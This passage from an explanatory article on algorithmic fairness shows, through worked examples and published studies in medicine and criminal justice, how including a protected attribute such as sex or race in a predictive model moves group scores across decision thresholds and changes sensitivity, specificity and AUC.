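# Protected attributes in predictive models: effects on group error rates and the meaning of variable importance

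## Scores, thresholds and error rates by group

A predictive model estimates how likely a person is to have, now or in the future, an outcome such as a malignant tumor, an unpaid loan, an arrest after release from custody or an unfinished degree. Hospitals, banks, courts and universities use these estimates to decide whom to test, fund, detain or help. The records used to train the models often include sex, race or age. These are protected attributes, meaning that law or ethics restricts treating people differently because of them. Developers can include a protected attribute as a model input or leave it out. This choice sometimes changes how often the model misses cases or raises false alarms in each group.

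### From inputs to a decision

The inputs are facts about a person that are known when the prediction is made, such as age, body weight or a test result. In training, a fitting procedure uses past records to find the way of combining the inputs that best matches the recorded outcomes. Logistic regression, a common method, gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk score between 0 and 1. More flexible methods combine the inputs in more complicated ways but usually produce the same kind of score.

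A threshold turns the score into a decision by flagging everyone whose score is at or above it. The right threshold depends on how harmful false positives are compared with false negatives. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of the ADNEX model, which estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between an advanced and a conservative operation, often with a threshold of 10%. A 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9, so this threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every one on a malignant tumor. Clinicians from different countries disagreed about the right threshold, with answers from 5% to 40%.

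### Counting the errors

ADNEX was built on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894 other women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor. The results at the 10% threshold were as follows.

| | Malignant tumor | Benign tumor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score of 10% or more) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives | 578 |
| Unflagged (score under 10%) | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives | 316 |
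| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. The other 5% is the false negative rate. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the model leaves unflagged, 296 of 460, or 64%, which makes the false positive rate 36%. The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome, 434 of 894, or 49%. The positive predictive value, calculated from the top row rather than a column, is the share of flagged women who had a malignant tumor, 414 of 578, or 72%.

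Lowering the threshold moves women from the bottom row (predicted negative) to the top row (predicted positive). Sensitivity then rises or stays the same, while specificity falls or stays the same, so a pair of error rates describes a model only at the threshold used to calculate them.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random case scores higher than a random non-case, with ties counted as half. A score unrelated to the outcome would have an AUC of 0.5. The table contains 434 × 460 = 199,640 pairs of one malignant and one benign tumor. If the only information were whether the model flagged each woman, the malignant case would rank higher in 414 × 296 = 122,544 pairs and tie in another 73,816, giving an AUC of 0.80. The full scores also rank the women within the flagged and unflagged sets,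 which raises the AUC to 0.91.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same while the error rates change. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUC. But at the 10% threshold, the model would then flag nobody, and its sensitivity would be zero.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. If a model is calibrated, about 20 in every 100 people given a risk of 20% turn out to be cases. The table gives only the observed number of cases; the predicted number is the sum of the scores. ADNEX underestimated risk in these women. They had 434 malignant tumors, 23% more than the scores implied, so the scores must have summed to roughly 353. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the scores with a method that preserves their order, sensitivity at the 10% threshold rose and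 specificity fell. Calibration is also a fairly weak guarantee, because a model that gave all 894 women a risk of 49% would match the overall frequency without helping to tell which women had malignant tumors.

### The same rates within a group

An auditor can fill in a separate table for each group, such as men and women, and calculate all of these quantities from it. Gaps between groups usually appear even when the scores are calibrated for each group, so a gap does not by itself show that the model works badly for one of them.

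Suppose a model's scores take only two values, 20% and 60%, are calibrated in every group, and lead to a flag when they exceed 50%. In one group of 200 people, 100 score 60% and 100 score 20%, so 60 of the high scorers and 20 of the low scorers are cases. The model flags 60 of the 80 cases, a sensitivity of 75%, and leaves 80 of the 120 non-cases unflagged, a specificity of 67%. In a second group of 200, 50 people score 60% and 150 score 20%. This puts 30 cases above the threshold and 30 below it, so sensitivity is 50%, while specificity is 120 of 140, or 86%. The scores are calibrated in both groups and the threshold is the same, but the first group has more false alarms and fewer missed cases.

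When scores are calibrated, a group's expected sensitivity is the summed risk of its flagged members divided by the summed risk of all its members. Its expected specificity is calculated the same way, using unflagged members instead of flagged ones and one minus the risk instead of the risk. Both depend on how risk is distributed around the threshold. Groups with different base rates must have different risk distributions, and groups with the same base rate can still differ in sensitivity and specificity if risk is more spread out in one of them.

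In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) show the effect in diabetes screening. They estimated risk from age, body mass index and race in a survey of about 15,000 American adults. Diabetes was more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among White Americans (9%). With a screening threshold of 1.5% risk for everyone, the false positive rate was 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for White Americans. Screening the same share of each group would require thresholds of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for White Americans. Some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would then go untested, and some White Americans at low risk would be tested unnecessarily.

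An earlier paper of the same title, by Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), used records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offense. Their model ranked defendants about equally well in the two groups, with an AUC of 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but at a threshold of 25% the false positive rate was much higher for black defendants. They then deliberately worsened the scores for black defendants by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for black defendants fell to 0.57, barely better than chance, so having equal error rates does not show that a model predicts equally well for both groups.

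A well-known dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score used in the same county, turned on this arithmetic. Journalists at ProPublica reported that its false positive rate was higher for black defendants and concluded that it was biased. Its developers answered that its positive predictive value was equal across race. The cells of the table tie these quantities together:

false positive rate = sensitivity × [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − positive predictive value) / positive predictive value]

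If two groups have different base rates but the same sensitivity and the same positive predictive value, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model never produces a false positive or never flags a case.

A model with different error rates across groups may still be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a group's higher false positive rate can come from a higher base rate or from a lower threshold for that group, and an auditor cannot tell which from the rate alone. The outcome data may also be inaccurate, and error rates are calculated as if the recorded outcomes were true. Rearrest, for example, is an imperfect record of reoffending, and police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same offenses, particularly minor ones such as drug use.

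### Aware and blind models

An aware model receives the protected attribute as an input, and a blind model is trained on the same data without that input. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) calls them "subgroup-aware" and "subgroup-agnostic" and describes the best possible version of each. Y = 1 denotes a case, A is the attribute and X is all the other inputs. The best blind model returns P(Y = 1 | X), the frequency of the outcome among everyone with the same X. The best aware model returns P(Y = 1 | X, A), the frequency among people who share both X and the group.

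A model that is blind to sex gives a man and a woman the same score if their other inputs are identical, and that score averages over the men and women who have those inputs. An aware model can give them different scores. The ideal blind and aware models agree when the outcome is equally common among men and women with the same other inputs. Even the ideal aware model, which is calibrated within every group, does not generally have equal sensitivity and specificity across groups.

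Computer scientists call the policy of withholding the attribute "fairness through unawareness". *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) gives the usual definition, that an algorithm is fair so long as it makes no explicit use of protected attributes. The same paper notes an obvious weakness, that the remaining inputs can include proxies that carry information about the attribute. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) adds that group membership is sometimes informative itself, and a model without it loses that information. Some arguments for withholding the attribute have little to do with accuracy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who are mostly critical of the policy, grant that race-specific medical scores could encourage false ideas about inherent differences between races, and that sex-specific scores in court could reduce trust in the justice system. In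 some settings, the law forbids such group-specific scores.

An attribute can be recorded to check a model's performance without being used for prediction. A hospital can train a model without patients' sex, keep that information in a separate file, and later compare the model's errors for men and women. Van Calster and colleagues recommend checking calibration in subgroups defined by variables that "may or may not be used as predictors". Auditors can't compare groups directly if nobody recorded the attribute. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons why this information is often missing: European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, American creditors face limits on collecting applicants' race or sex, and some people prefer not to answer. Auditors can then guess each person's group from other information,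 such as geography, but wrong guesses can make a gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is.

### What a sex or gender column records

A column headed "sex" usually contains M or F, but those letters can stand for different things. They may record the sex assigned at birth, typically based on the newborn's genitals. They may be a legal marker copied from a passport or driver's license, and a transgender person's documents can disagree with one another. They may also be the person's own answer to a question about gender, or a clerk's guess at the front desk. *Sex Trouble* (Albert and Delano, 2022) describes how American medical records mix these up. Many systems had a single field, which might hold sex assigned at birth, gender identity or an "administrative gender" kept for purposes such as billing. Some transgender patients changed the entry so that doctors would treat them with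 respect, and the field's meaning in a given hospital can depend on the local rules for changing one's name.

None of the machine learning papers on health records that Albert and Delano found explained how the sex data had been gathered or what it meant. In one of their examples, a 2017 study of suicide attempts found "gender" to be a significant predictor. The medical center that supplied the records only began collecting gender identity that year, so the column almost certainly held something else. Transgender people have a markedly higher risk of suicide, and a column that doesn't record gender identity could easily hide this.

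This limits what any result about the column can mean. If a model predicts better with it, the recorded marker carries information about the outcome, but that information might come from hormones, anatomy, unequal treatment or who does the childcare. Albert and Delano mention a Spanish study of Covid-19 that seems to have taken sex from a demographic field and then offered both ovarian hormones and caring responsibilities as explanations. The marker is a poor guide even to biology, because women before and after menopause are both marked F but have quite different estrogen levels. Error rates "for women" are error rates for people marked F, and a column with two permitted values has no value for anyone who is neither a man nor a woman.

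A developer whose data includes a protected attribute needs to know whether giving it to the model changes each group's error rates, how to interpret any importance score the software reports for it, and how much both answers would change if the data came from a different sample of people.

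## How adding the attribute moves people across the threshold

The best blind score is an average of the scores that the best aware model gives people who differ only in the protected attribute. Adding the attribute replaces that average with each group's own risk. Scores typically rise in one group and fall in the other, and decisions change for the people whose scores cross the threshold.

### The blind score as an average

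Let r(x, a) be the true risk of people in group a who have inputs x. The best aware model returns exactly this number, and the best blind model returns a weighted average of it:

blind score at x = sum over groups j of [share of group j among people with inputs x] × r(x, j)

The weights are the groups' shares of the people at x, which can be very different from their shares of the whole population. For example, most people who are 190 cm tall are men, so if height is one of the inputs, the blind score for someone of that height will be close to the men's risk.

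With two groups, numbered 0 and 1, let p(x) be group 1's share at x. The blind score is then p(x) × r(x, 1) + (1 − p(x)) × r(x, 0). Subtracting it from each group's own risk shows how far the scores move when the developer adds the attribute:

change for group 1 = (1 − p(x)) × [r(x, 1) − r(x, 0)]

change for group 0 = −p(x) × [r(x, 1) − r(x, 0)]

The term in square brackets is the risk gap at x. It appears in both lines with opposite signs, so the two groups' scores move in opposite directions, and the scores of the group that is rarer at x move further. Suppose the risk at x is 40% for men and 20% for women. If men and women are equally common at x, the blind score is 30%, and adding sex raises men's scores by 10 points and lowers women's by 10. If 90% of the people at x are men, the blind score is 38%, and adding sex raises men's scores by 2 points and lowers women's by 18. The changes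 cancel out across the people at x (for every 100 people, 90 men gain 180 points in total and 10 women lose 180), so adding the attribute doesn't change the average score.

Researchers can use the formula to get blind scores without training a second model. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk*, studied predictions for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Gotkine (2024) reports in *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* that they produced the race-unaware predictions by "statistical marginalization", which means averaging the race-aware ones over race. This prevents accidents in training from causing differences between the two sets of scores.

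### An example with women and men

A clinic sees 1,000 women and 1,000 men and has one input for each patient, a test result that is low, middle or high. The results have the same distribution in both groups, so a patient's result doesn't help predict their sex, and p(x) is one half at every result. But at each result, men have a higher risk than women.

| Test result | People in each group | Women's risk | Female cases | Men's risk | Male cases | Blind score |
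|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 5% | 25 | 10% | 50 | 7.5% |
| Middle | 300 | 20% | 60 | 40% | 120 | 30% |
| High | 200 | 50% | 100 | 70% | 140 | 60% |
| Total | 1,000 | 18.5% | 185 | 31% | 310 | |

The blind scores average 24.75% in both groups. This is 6.25 points too high for women and 6.25 points too low for men, although the blind model is perfectly calibrated across all 2,000 patients.

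Suppose the clinic flags everyone with a score of at least 25%. The blind model flags all patients with middle or high results. Adding sex to the model lowers the score of women with middle results from 30% to 20%, which is below the threshold. It raises the score of men with middle results from 30% to 40%, but they were already flagged. No other patients cross the threshold, so the only change is that 300 women are no longer flagged. Of these women, 60 are cases and 240 are not.

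The next table gives the error rates at this threshold and at two others.

| Threshold | Group | Blind: sensitivity | Blind: specificity | Aware: sensitivity | Aware: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Women | 86.5% | 58.3% | 54.1% | 87.7% |
| 25% | Men | 83.9% | 65.2% | 83.9% | 65.2% |
| 35% | Women | 54.1% | 87.7% | 54.1% | 87.7% |
| 35% | Men | 45.2% | 91.3% | 83.9% | 65.2% |
| 45% | Women | 54.1% | 87.7% | 54.1% | 87.7% |
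| 45% | Men | 45.2% | 91.3% | 45.2% | 91.3% |

At the 25% threshold, the blind model finds a slightly higher share of female cases than of male cases. The aware model is calibrated for each sex, and the share of female cases it finds is 30 percentage points lower. Whether this trade is good for women depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

At a threshold of 35%, adding sex changes decisions for men instead. Men with middle results go from 30% to 40% and are now flagged, while women with middle results stay unflagged. At 45%, nobody's decision changes. With the same two models, the threshold therefore determines whose error rates change when sex is added. In this example, adding sex changes some decisions only if the threshold is between 5% and 10%, between 20% and 40%, or between 50% and 70%.

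A single threshold on the blind score amounts to a different threshold on true risk for each group. In their diabetes example, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that screening everyone with a race-blind score of at least 1.5% effectively means screening White patients whose true risk is at least 1% and Asian patients whose true risk is at least 3%. At that score, Asian patients' true risk is 1.5 points above the blind score and White patients' is 0.5 points below it, which fits the rule that the smaller group moves further.

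### What happens to the AUC

Adding sex raises the AUC for all 2,000 patients from 0.780 to 0.806. The 495 cases and 1,505 non-cases form 744,975 pairs of one case and one non-case. When both patients in a pair are the same sex, their order doesn't change, because a higher test result still means a higher score. The AUC therefore stays at 0.784 among women and 0.788 among men.

The whole gain comes from the 94,600 pairs of a man and a woman with the same test result, which the blind model scores as ties. The man is the case in 66,550 of these pairs and the woman in 28,050. The aware model always ranks the man higher, so it ranks 66,550 pairs correctly. The blind model gets half credit for each tie, equivalent to 47,300 correct pairs. The difference is 19,250 pairs, or 2.6% of all pairs.

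The AUC rises by 0.026 whatever threshold the clinic uses, so a clinic that flags patients at 45% would see that gain even though it would flag exactly the same people as before.

Overall metrics can also hide large changes in decisions. *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (Chouldechova and G'Sell, 2017) compared two ways of predicting reoffending among 6,150 defendants in Broward County, the COMPAS score and a simple count of prior offenses. The AUC was 0.70 for COMPAS and 0.67 for the count, the accuracy was 66% and 64%, and both methods classified about 40% of defendants as high-risk. But they classified 32% of the defendants differently. Neither method is a blind or aware version of the other, but a blind and an aware model can differ in the same way, so a developer has to compare their decisions person by person to find out whose decisions the attribute changes.

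### When no decision changes

Adding the attribute can leave every decision unchanged because people with the same other inputs have the same risk regardless of group, because those inputs already reveal the group, or because no one's score changes enough to cross the threshold.

If there is no risk gap, then r(x, 1) = r(x, 0) at every x, and the blind and aware scores are identical. Base rates can still differ greatly. Men might have the disease more often than women only because more of them smoke, in which case adding sex to a model that already includes smoking would not change its predictions. Manski and colleagues, in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, say that a variable has predictive power if it changes the probability of illness given the other variables. Corbett-Davies and Goel say that developers can safely remove a protected attribute that adds no predictive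 power. They also point out that if race and sex added none, a developer could train an accurate model for everyone using data on only white men, given enough of them. Representative training data is often most important when the attribute does add information.

*Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for whether an attribute matters to a model. The developer picks a person at random, makes 100,000 synthetic records of that person that differ only in the sensitive attribute, and sees whether the predictions vary. If they hardly vary, the developer could drop the attribute. The check is easy to run, but it measures the effect of changing a person's attribute rather than the effect of dropping the attribute from the model. Changing the recorded sex of a woman with a middle result to male raises her aware score by the full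 risk gap of 20 points, while dropping sex from the model raises her score by only 10. The answer also depends on the person picked, because the gap is only 5 points for a low result.

If the inputs already reveal a person's group, p(x) is 0 or 1, and the formula gives no change in that person's score. For example, a hospital might withhold sex from a model but include the number of past pregnancies and the result of a prostate examination. For patients with either entry, the inputs reveal their sex, so the blind score already equals the risk in the patient's own group, even if the risk gap between the groups is large.

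When the inputs almost reveal the group, adding it can still change some people's predictions substantially. If 95% of the people at some x are men and the risk gap is 20 points, adding sex moves the men's predictions by 1 point and the women's by 19. The blind model is nearly right for most people there but badly wrong for the few women whose records look like men's. A developer who concluded that including sex would make no difference because the inputs already predict it very well would overlook these women.

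In the remaining case, the scores change but nobody crosses the threshold, as in the clinic at 45%. The clinic's blind model gives only three different scores, with wide gaps between them, so the scores can shift without crossing a threshold that lies in a gap. When a model has many inputs, or continuous ones such as age and blood pressure, some people usually have scores close to any threshold.

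Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove a theorem whose assumptions rule out all three possibilities. They assume that the aware risk varies by more than some fixed amount among people with the same blind score. With two groups, the variance of the aware risk at x is p(x) × (1 − p(x)) × (risk gap)², which is zero if there is no gap or if x reveals the group. They also assume that both kinds of score are spread continuously around the threshold, with some people just above it and some just below. Under these assumptions, if the threshold correctly reflects the benefits and drawbacks of a flag, no blind rule does as well as flagging people whose aware risk exceeds it. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues note is not always as large as one might expect.

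Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, counted the people who crossed the threshold when a real calculator was revised. UTICalc estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in young children with fever, to help doctors decide whether to take a urine sample with a catheter. Its first version included race. A 2022 version dropped race and added the duration of the fever and any history of these infections. Anderson and colleagues fed each version into a model of the doctor's decision. Among 112 Black children, switching to the newer version changed the recommendation from no catheter to a catheter for 27 and from a catheter to no catheter for 7. Among 180 other children, 8 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 35 lost one. The groups mostly moved in opposite directions, and the total number of catheter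 recommendations fell by just 7. The two new inputs probably explain why some children moved against their group's trend, so the counts do not isolate the effect of race.

### Movement along the ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every pair of error rates that a score can produce. To draw it, one lowers the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom and, at each step, plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the model flags nobody, and ends at the top right, where it flags everybody. The area under the curve is called the AUC.

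Each group has its own ROC curve, which depends only on how the score ranks the members of that group. The curve for women in the clinic has two points between its ends. If the clinic flags only high results, the false positive rate is 12.3% and the sensitivity is 54.1%. If it also flags middle results, these rise to 41.7% and 86.5%. Both models rank the women in the same order, so they share this curve. At the 25% threshold, switching from the blind model to the aware model moves women from the upper point to the lower one.

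When a group moves along a fixed curve, its sensitivity and specificity can't both improve, just as they can't when the threshold changes. The 300 women who lose their flag include both cases and non-cases, so sensitivity falls and specificity rises among women. The aware model is no better than the blind one at telling which women have the disease, but it corrects the level of their predicted risk relative to the men's.

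Logistic regression shows why this happens so often. An aware model with no interaction terms (which would let the effect of one input depend on another) calculates

log-odds of the outcome = constant + weighted sum of the other inputs + c × A

where A is 1 for men and 0 for women, and c is the weight on sex. Every man gets the same addition c and every woman gets none. Adding the same number to everyone in a group can't reorder the group, and neither can converting log-odds to probabilities, because a higher log-odds always means a higher probability. If the weights on the other inputs stay the same, adding sex only slides each group's scores up or down.

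A constant shift keeps the results in the same order, but the order can also stay the same when the shift varies somewhat. In the clinic, men's odds of disease are 2.1 times women's for a low result, 2.7 times for a middle result and 2.3 times for a high result, yet the order does not change. A logistic regression without interactions would use one ratio for all three, and would estimate the risk for a middle result at about 21% for women and 39% for men. It would make the same decisions as the ideal aware model at all three thresholds in the table.

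Adding sex doesn't change the ranking within each group, so it has the same effect as using a different threshold for each group on the blind score. A clinic could reproduce the aware model's decisions at a 25% threshold by keeping the blind scores and setting the threshold at 25% for men and 45% for women.

Chest X-ray models provide evidence that groups can be at different points on similar curves. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 models. Each model predicted one finding, such as pneumonia, from the image alone and used the same threshold for all patients. In data from two hospitals, none of the models showed a statistically significant difference in AUC between race groups. The false positive rate differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The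 median differences were 12 and 6 false positives per 100 images without the finding. The group with the lowest false positive rate also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, as expected if the groups differ mainly in how high their scores are.

This does not prove that the models rank patients equally well in every group. Some groups were fairly small (the test data included 552 Hispanic or Latino patients, all from one hospital), so real differences in AUC could have gone undetected. Still, the results support Lotfinia and colleagues' advice to examine each group's threshold before retraining a model to remove a difference between groups.

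Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue more generally in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a preference for fairness should not change how a developer estimates risk, though it can change how people use the estimates, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups. In their example of college admissions, including race can increase both equity and efficiency. By the same argument, aware scores give the clinic more options. If the clinic adds sex but still wants to find the 60 cases among women with middle results, it can lower the women's threshold to 20%, which restores the blind model's decisions exactly. A clinic with only the blind scores and no record of sex can't reproduce the aware model's decisions, because it can't unflag the women with middle results without also unflagging the men.

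The effect of adding the attribute depends largely on whether the decision maker may set a separate threshold for each group. If law or policy requires one threshold for everybody, adding the attribute determines where each group falls on its curve, and the decision maker can't then adjust one group's position without affecting the other's.

### When the other weights change too

In practice, a developer who adds an attribute retrains the whole model, which also changes the weights on the other inputs. In an ordinary logistic regression, including a weight for sex makes the average score for each sex equal its base rate in the training data. The other weights then capture only differences within each sex, whereas in the blind model they also captured some of the difference between women and men.

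If men have a higher risk and height has no effect of its own, a blind model will still give some weight to height as a proxy for sex, because tall people are more often men. Suppose it adds 2 points for each unit of the test result and 1 point for each unit of height. A tall woman with a test result of 2 and a height of 3 gets 7 points, and a short woman with a test result of 3 and a height of 0 gets 6. Once the developer adds sex, the weight on height drops to zero. If the weight on the test result stays at 2, the tall woman gets 4 points and the short woman still gets 6, so their order reverses.

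Reordering women in this way gives them a new ROC curve, so their sensitivity and specificity can both improve and their AUC can rise. No change of threshold could have improved the ranking given by the blind scores. If the model has only one other input and its weight keeps the same sign, retraining can change how spread out the scores are but can't reorder anyone within a group.

The order can also change if an input means different things in different groups. Suppose low, middle and high results on the clinic's test instead meant risks of 5%, 50% and 20% for women and 10%, 20% and 70% for men. The blind scores would be 7.5%, 35% and 45%. At a threshold of 40%, the blind model would flag women with high results and miss those with middle results, who are at much greater risk. Adding sex and its interaction with the test result would raise sensitivity for women from 19% to 70% and specificity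 from 80% to 81%. A logistic regression without the interaction couldn't do this because it must rank the three results in the same order for both sexes.

More flexible methods can find interactions that the modeler didn't specify, so adding an attribute may affect parts of the same group differently. Chouldechova and G'Sell trained two random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and treated a positive prediction as approval for a hypothetical loan. Both models used each person's sex, age, type of work and education, and one also used race and marital status. With the extra attributes, overall approval rates rose for both men and women. But approval rates fell sharply for unmarried men with at least a college degree, and the gap between men's and women's approval rates reversed among married people with more than a high school education.

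## Measured effects in medicine and criminal justice

Studies of cancer patients, emergency department visits and people with criminal records all fit the rule that adding a protected attribute moves flags toward the group with the higher remaining risk. The groups that gain flags differ between settings because the groups with higher recorded risk differ. To judge whether the change is an improvement, a developer also has to know how harmful each kind of error is and whether the recorded outcomes measure the right thing.

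### Recurrence of colorectal cancer

Cancer of the colon or rectum sometimes returns after surgeons remove the tumor, and doctors can use an estimate of that risk to decide how closely to monitor each patient. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) covers 4,230 patients who had this surgery between 2008 and 2013 at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system. White patients had the lowest three-year recurrence rate, 9.5%, and Black patients had the highest, 13.8%.

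Khor and colleagues compared Cox regression models that differed only in how they used race and ethnicity. Cox models estimate how quickly an event tends to happen and can give each patient's risk over a set period. The race-neutral model used predictors such as cancer stage. The race-sensitive model added race and ethnicity and let their effect depend on stage, and two more elaborate models gave them a larger role. The researchers fitted each model to four fifths of the patients, predicted the three-year risk of recurrence for the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every patient had a prediction from a model fitted without them. They flagged patients with a predicted risk of at least 5%, a low threshold because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test.

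The AUC was 0.75 for both the race-neutral and the race-sensitive model, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.72 to 0.77. The error rates within each group, shown in the next table with their 95% confidence intervals, changed much more.

| Patients | Recurrence in 3 years | False negative rate, race-neutral | False negative rate, race-sensitive | False positive rate, race-neutral | False positive rate, race-sensitive |
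|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White (2,249) | 9.5% | 3.1% (0.8 to 6.2) | 7.9% (4.3 to 11.9) | 69.1% (67.0 to 71.1) | 64.1% (62.0 to 66.1) |
| Hispanic (937) | 13.0% | 12.0% (6.0 to 18.6) | 9.2% (3.9 to 14.9) | 70.0% (66.8 to 73.3) | 75.7% (72.3 to 78.7) |
| Black (554) | 13.8% | 8.3% (2.1 to 15.5) | 7.0% (1.8 to 13.4) | 65.0% (60.5 to 69.2) | 74.9% (70.8 to 78.7) |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander (490) | 12.5% | 10.0% (2.3 to 18.8) | 1.6% (−0.8 to 5.2) | 64.4% (59.4 to 68.9) | 81.9% (77.6 to 85.5) |

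When the model included race, it flagged fewer White patients, so it missed more of their recurrences and raised fewer false alarms. It flagged more patients in the other three groups, missing fewer recurrences and raising more false alarms. Some of the difference in recurrence rates between groups evidently remained among patients with the same stage and other inputs. White patients made up about half of the sample and their false positive rate changed least, which also fits the rule that error rates change less for larger groups.

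Nearly all of this disappears in the results for all patients combined, where the false negative rate rose from 7.2% to 7.3% and the false positive rate from 68.2% to 69.9%.

The evidence of a difference between the two models is stronger for false positives than for false negatives. In three of the four groups, the models' confidence intervals for the false positive rate don't overlap. The intervals for the false negative rate overlap in every group, because few patients had a recurrence. The rise in that rate among White patients represents about 10 more missed recurrences out of roughly 214, and the fall among Black patients represents about one fewer. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, since both models made predictions for the same patients, but a change of one recurrence is very weak evidence.

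Including race improved calibration for Black patients. Khor and colleagues measured calibration with a slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are as spread out as observed risks. The race-neutral model had a slope of 1.00 for all patients together but 1.51 (1.08 to 1.93) for Black patients, so its predictions for Black patients were too bunched together, too high for those at low risk and too low for those at high risk. With race included, the slope for Black patients was 1.09 (0.76 to 1.45).

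Khor and colleagues concluded that including race made the model fairer by several measures, such as calibration and false negative rates. However, the gap in false positive rates between the groups with the highest and lowest rates grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points, while the corresponding gap in false negative rates shrank only from 8.9 to 7.6 points.

### Admission from an emergency department

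In a study of emergency care, adding race had the opposite effect on Black and Hispanic patients. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) used records of 376,211 visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. Its models predicted whether a visit would end in admission from information available soon after arrival, such as the patient's main complaint, age, sex, vital signs and urgency rating. About 43% of White patients' visits ended in admission, compared with 29% of Black patients' and 25% of Hispanic patients'.

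Licoppe and colleagues trained two neural networks, one with race as an input and one without. Two networks can give different predictions just because training started from different random weights or used the records in a different order. To limit this, they gave both networks the same starting weights, except for the extra weights on race, and trained them on the same batches of records. They repeated this training 50 times with the same split of the data and averaged the predictions. They tested the models on 112,864 visits kept out of training, although some patients had visits in both sets.

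| Patients | Visits ending in admission | Average change in score from adding race | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race | Specificity without race | Specificity with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.4% | +1.9 points | 64.7% | 65.4% | 82.9% | 82.1% |
| Asian | 31.1% | −1.2 points | 58.0% | 54.5% | 89.9% | 91.1% |
| Other | 30.4% | −1.0 points | 58.4% | 55.2% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
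| Black | 28.6% | −3.1 points | 53.5% | 43.2% | 88.6% | 92.9% |
| Hispanic | 25.0% | −5.0 points | 48.9% | 38.9% | 89.9% | 94.3% |

(The score changes in the paper's abstract are different because they come from a run in which the researchers made the groups equal in size.)

Scores rose for the group with the highest admission rate and fell for the other four, most of all for the two groups with the lowest rates. Weighted by group size, the changes add up to about −0.1 points, close to the zero expected when a developer adds an attribute to an ideal model. The AUC rose only from 0.8381 to 0.8388. But for both Black and Hispanic patients, sensitivity fell by about 10 points and specificity rose by about 4.

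The model with race flagged about 1,500 fewer of the 25,073 test visits by Black patients than the model without it. Roughly 735 of these visits had ended in admission and 775 had not. The net change was 6% of visits for Black patients, while the net changes in all five groups add up to only about 2.5% of all test visits. Both percentages are minimums for the share of visits whose flags changed, because a visit that gained a flag can cancel out another in the same group that lost one.

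Licoppe and colleagues also tested whether the race entries caused the changes. When they shuffled the entries among patients before making predictions, the average change in each group shrank to less than 1 point.

They then calculated Shapley values, which measure a variable's average contribution to a prediction over all the orders in which the variables could be revealed. The main complaint contributed by far the most, followed by age, urgency and whether the patient came by ambulance. Race contributed only modestly. A developer who looked only at this ranking, or only at the AUC, would have had little reason to expect a 10-point drop in sensitivity for two groups.

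The two medical studies show the same mechanism with opposite effects on Black and Hispanic patients. These patients had a higher recorded rate of cancer recurrence than White patients, and they gained flags when race was included. In the other study, they had a lower recorded rate of admission and lost flags. A general claim that including race helps or harms minority patients would therefore be wrong in one of these settings, even if a flag were always good for the patient.

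### Sex in recidivism scores

Most studies of sex in criminal justice test risk scores that ignore sex, without comparing them to a model that includes it. But if women and men with the same score are rearrested at different rates, the difference shows which way adding sex would move each group's scores.

American federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which does not include sex as a factor, to decide who needs the most intensive supervision and services. Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp tested it on 14,310 offenders in *Gender, Risk Assessment, and Sanctioning* (2016), quoted in Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*. The score predicted new arrests well for both sexes but overestimated women's risk. Among people with "moderate" scores, women had a 37% chance of a new arrest and men a 52% chance.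 Across all scores, men were 1.53 times as likely as women with the same score to be arrested for any crime, and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one.

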